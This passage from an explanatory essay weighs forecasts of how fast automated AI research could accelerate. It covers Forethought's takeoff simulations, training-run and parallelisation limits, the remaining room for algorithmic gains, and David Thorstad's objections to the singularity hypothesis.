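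The starting date could also affect the speed. In a podcast interview written up by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, gave the end of 2028 as his median estimate for full automation of AI research. He argued that if countries agreed to wait and the agreement later broke down, developers might have 10 or 100 times as much compute, and everything would go faster. Yet in the project's simulations, early takeoffs tend to be faster. These claims are compatible because more chips make any given takeoff faster, but an early takeoff is a sign that AI improves easily, which would speed up the rest of the process too.

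### Waiting for training runs

A developer usually has to train a new model before its automated researchers can benefit from a better training algorithm. In the median run of Forethought's simulation, software doubles about ten times in the three to four months that the largest training runs take, so the researchers would spend that whole time working at the level of the old model.

The developer could shorten its training runs. On a fixed stock of chips, a run that lasts a tenth as long uses a tenth of the compute, which lowers the model's score by 9 to 15 ECI points, and a tenfold gain in efficiency restores those points. Forethought tests this in a variant of its model where training time must halve whenever the pace of software progress doubles, and each halving uses up one doubling of software. The results barely change, partly because Forethought had already allowed for training time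 when it estimated the first jump, and partly because the pace never doubles again after the jump in the median run of its model, so the requirement has little further effect.

The AI Futures Project found that training runs do slow takeoff, which suggests that this answer is too optimistic for the fastest cases. Developers can improve post-training and the software around a model without starting again from scratch, but some of the work in a training run can't be done in parallel because each update to the model's parameters depends on the one before. Extra chips can therefore make each update larger or quicker only up to a point.

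*Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) describes this as one of two limits on parallel work. The other is coordination, because a million AI researchers have to avoid duplicate work, learn from one another's results and combine them. The research equation allows for duplicated work but puts no limit on how fast research could go with enough researchers. Trammell proposes that only so much research effort can be useful at any given time, and that this maximum rises only as the methods for dividing up work improve.

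If the maximum rises more slowly than research effort, an explosion takes longer or doesn't happen, but nothing changes if the two rise equally fast. Suppose the maximum grows as A^π and research effort grows in proportion to A. Once the maximum binds, progress accelerates under the research equation only if r is above 1/π. A π of 0.8 therefore raises the threshold from 1 to 1.25, which is higher than several published estimates of r.

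AI systems may coordinate much better than people, since copies can start with the same knowledge and share everything they find. Trammell expects better coordination to produce a large one-time gain but not to remove the limit. Nobody has measured how fast the limit rises. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger teams of AI agents the same problem, such as training a small language model faster, and seeing when adding agents stops helping.

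### How much room is left?

Some algorithms are already close to optimal. Sorting a million items by comparing pairs takes at least 18.5 million comparisons in the worst case, and merge sort takes 19.0 million. An AI could reduce that count by less than 3%, however intelligent it was. If training methods were similarly close to their limit, a software explosion would end almost immediately.

Training almost certainly has much more room to improve than that, because people learn with so little computation. Forethought uses a common estimate that the brain performs about 10^24 operations while learning over a lifetime, and assumes that the first AI able to automate research will need about 10^28 to train. Allowing for errors in both numbers, matching human efficiency would be a gain of between 100-fold and a million-fold.

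Forethought expects a further 10^4- to 10^10-fold gain beyond the human level. By the standards of language models, a brain learns from far too little data for its size. It has about 10^14 synapses but takes in only about a billion data points in 30 years, counting each second of experience as one. Even an expert spends most of that time on things other than AI research. The brain's signals are also slow, and evolution could never redesign it from scratch.

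Together these ranges put the limit 10^6 to 10^16 times above the software that first automates research, or 55 to 240 ECI points. Human brains give some support for the lower part of this distance because they show that such learning is possible, though comparing brain activity to computer operations is rough. The upper part comes from multiplying seven guesses. Their highest values gave 10^14, which Forethought cut to 10^10 in case some of the guesses counted the same gain twice.

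Past progress is only a partial guide. The training time needed to match GPT-2 fell 700-fold in seven years, and even Forethought's lowest limit is more than a thousand times that gain. But the GPT-2 record measures how quickly developers can train a model to an old level of capability, and there might be much more room to get new capability out of a large, fixed amount of compute.

Some researchers expect a much earlier stop. Forethought notes that Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt that a software explosion would get beyond a tenfold gain in algorithms. That gain would be worth 9 to 15 points, and in the median run the explosion would reach it in less than three months. The disagreement is mainly about whether a shortage of chips or data would stop progress long before software reached its ultimate limits.

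### Faster research, slower everything else

An explosion could also be narrow. Cunningham and colleagues note that the feedback loop requires AI to improve only at the skills used to improve algorithms. Broader skills, on which most economic effects depend, may respond less to algorithmic efficiency. If effective compute rose 1,000-fold and broader skills responded a quarter as strongly as research skills, then at a slope of 6.5, AI would gain 45 points in research skills but only 11 in broader skills.

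There is some reason to expect a gap like this. A computer can quickly check whether a new optimiser lowers a model's loss, but it can take years to find out whether a business strategy or a medical treatment worked. The acceleration in 2024 also appeared mainly in measures that focus on mathematics and programming.

But automated researchers could also work on the broad skills, by building new training tasks or finding ways to learn from fewer examples. An AI that learned as efficiently as a person wouldn't need millions of recorded cases to pick up a new job. Research might not get that far if AI becomes excellent at some kinds of algorithmic improvement but remains poor at others, a second possibility that Cunningham and colleagues raise. The narrow loop would then stall too, because the improvements it couldn't make would eventually hold back the rest.

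Research taste is an important test here because it involves judging what is worth trying. According to the AI Futures Project, Claude Opus 5 matched human experts in research taste in preliminary results from P-Zero Research. This is evidence against a permanent gap in judgement, but the evaluation used tasks with verifiable answers, where one would expect AI to do best.

### Thorstad's objections

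The philosopher David Thorstad makes a more general case for doubt in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, a paper that Harris summarises. The hypothesis is that self-improving machines would become far more intelligent than people, fast enough to mark a break in human history. Thorstad argues that such an extraordinary claim needs strong evidence and that its supporters haven't provided it.

The paper discusses several limits on growth. Good ideas become harder to find, and a single slow step can hold up a whole process. Physical limits end trends such as the shrinking of transistors. In many fields, exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in performance.

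The research equation already includes the first of these objections in the exponent β, so that objection counts against acceleration only if r is too low. The objection that gains are linear is weaker than it looks, because a linear gain in a score can be an exponential gain in usefulness, as with chess ratings and the odds of winning. Physical limits on chips matter less for an explosion that uses the chips developers already have. The objection about slow steps is harder to answer, because nobody has good measurements of how much experiments, training runs or coordination would slow automated research.

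Thorstad also criticises an argument by the philosopher David Chalmers, who assumes that an increase in intelligence brings at least as large a proportional increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. That is close to assuming that the feedback loop has a strength of one or more. Thorstad is right that the assumption needs evidence, and the available estimates of the loop's strength fall on both sides of one.

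But a fast takeoff requires much less than a singularity. In the median run of Forethought's simulation, acceleration stops after less than five months and the second year is far slower than the first, yet AI still gains 41 to 66 ECI points in the first year. Someone who accepts all of Thorstad's reasons for expecting growth to slow could still expect a gain that large if the first jump is large enough. Thorstad's demand for evidence is strongest against the larger prediction of ten years of progress in one year. That prediction depends on returns to research staying high almost until progress reaches its limit, and on how far away that limit is, which Forethought calls a massive uncertainty.
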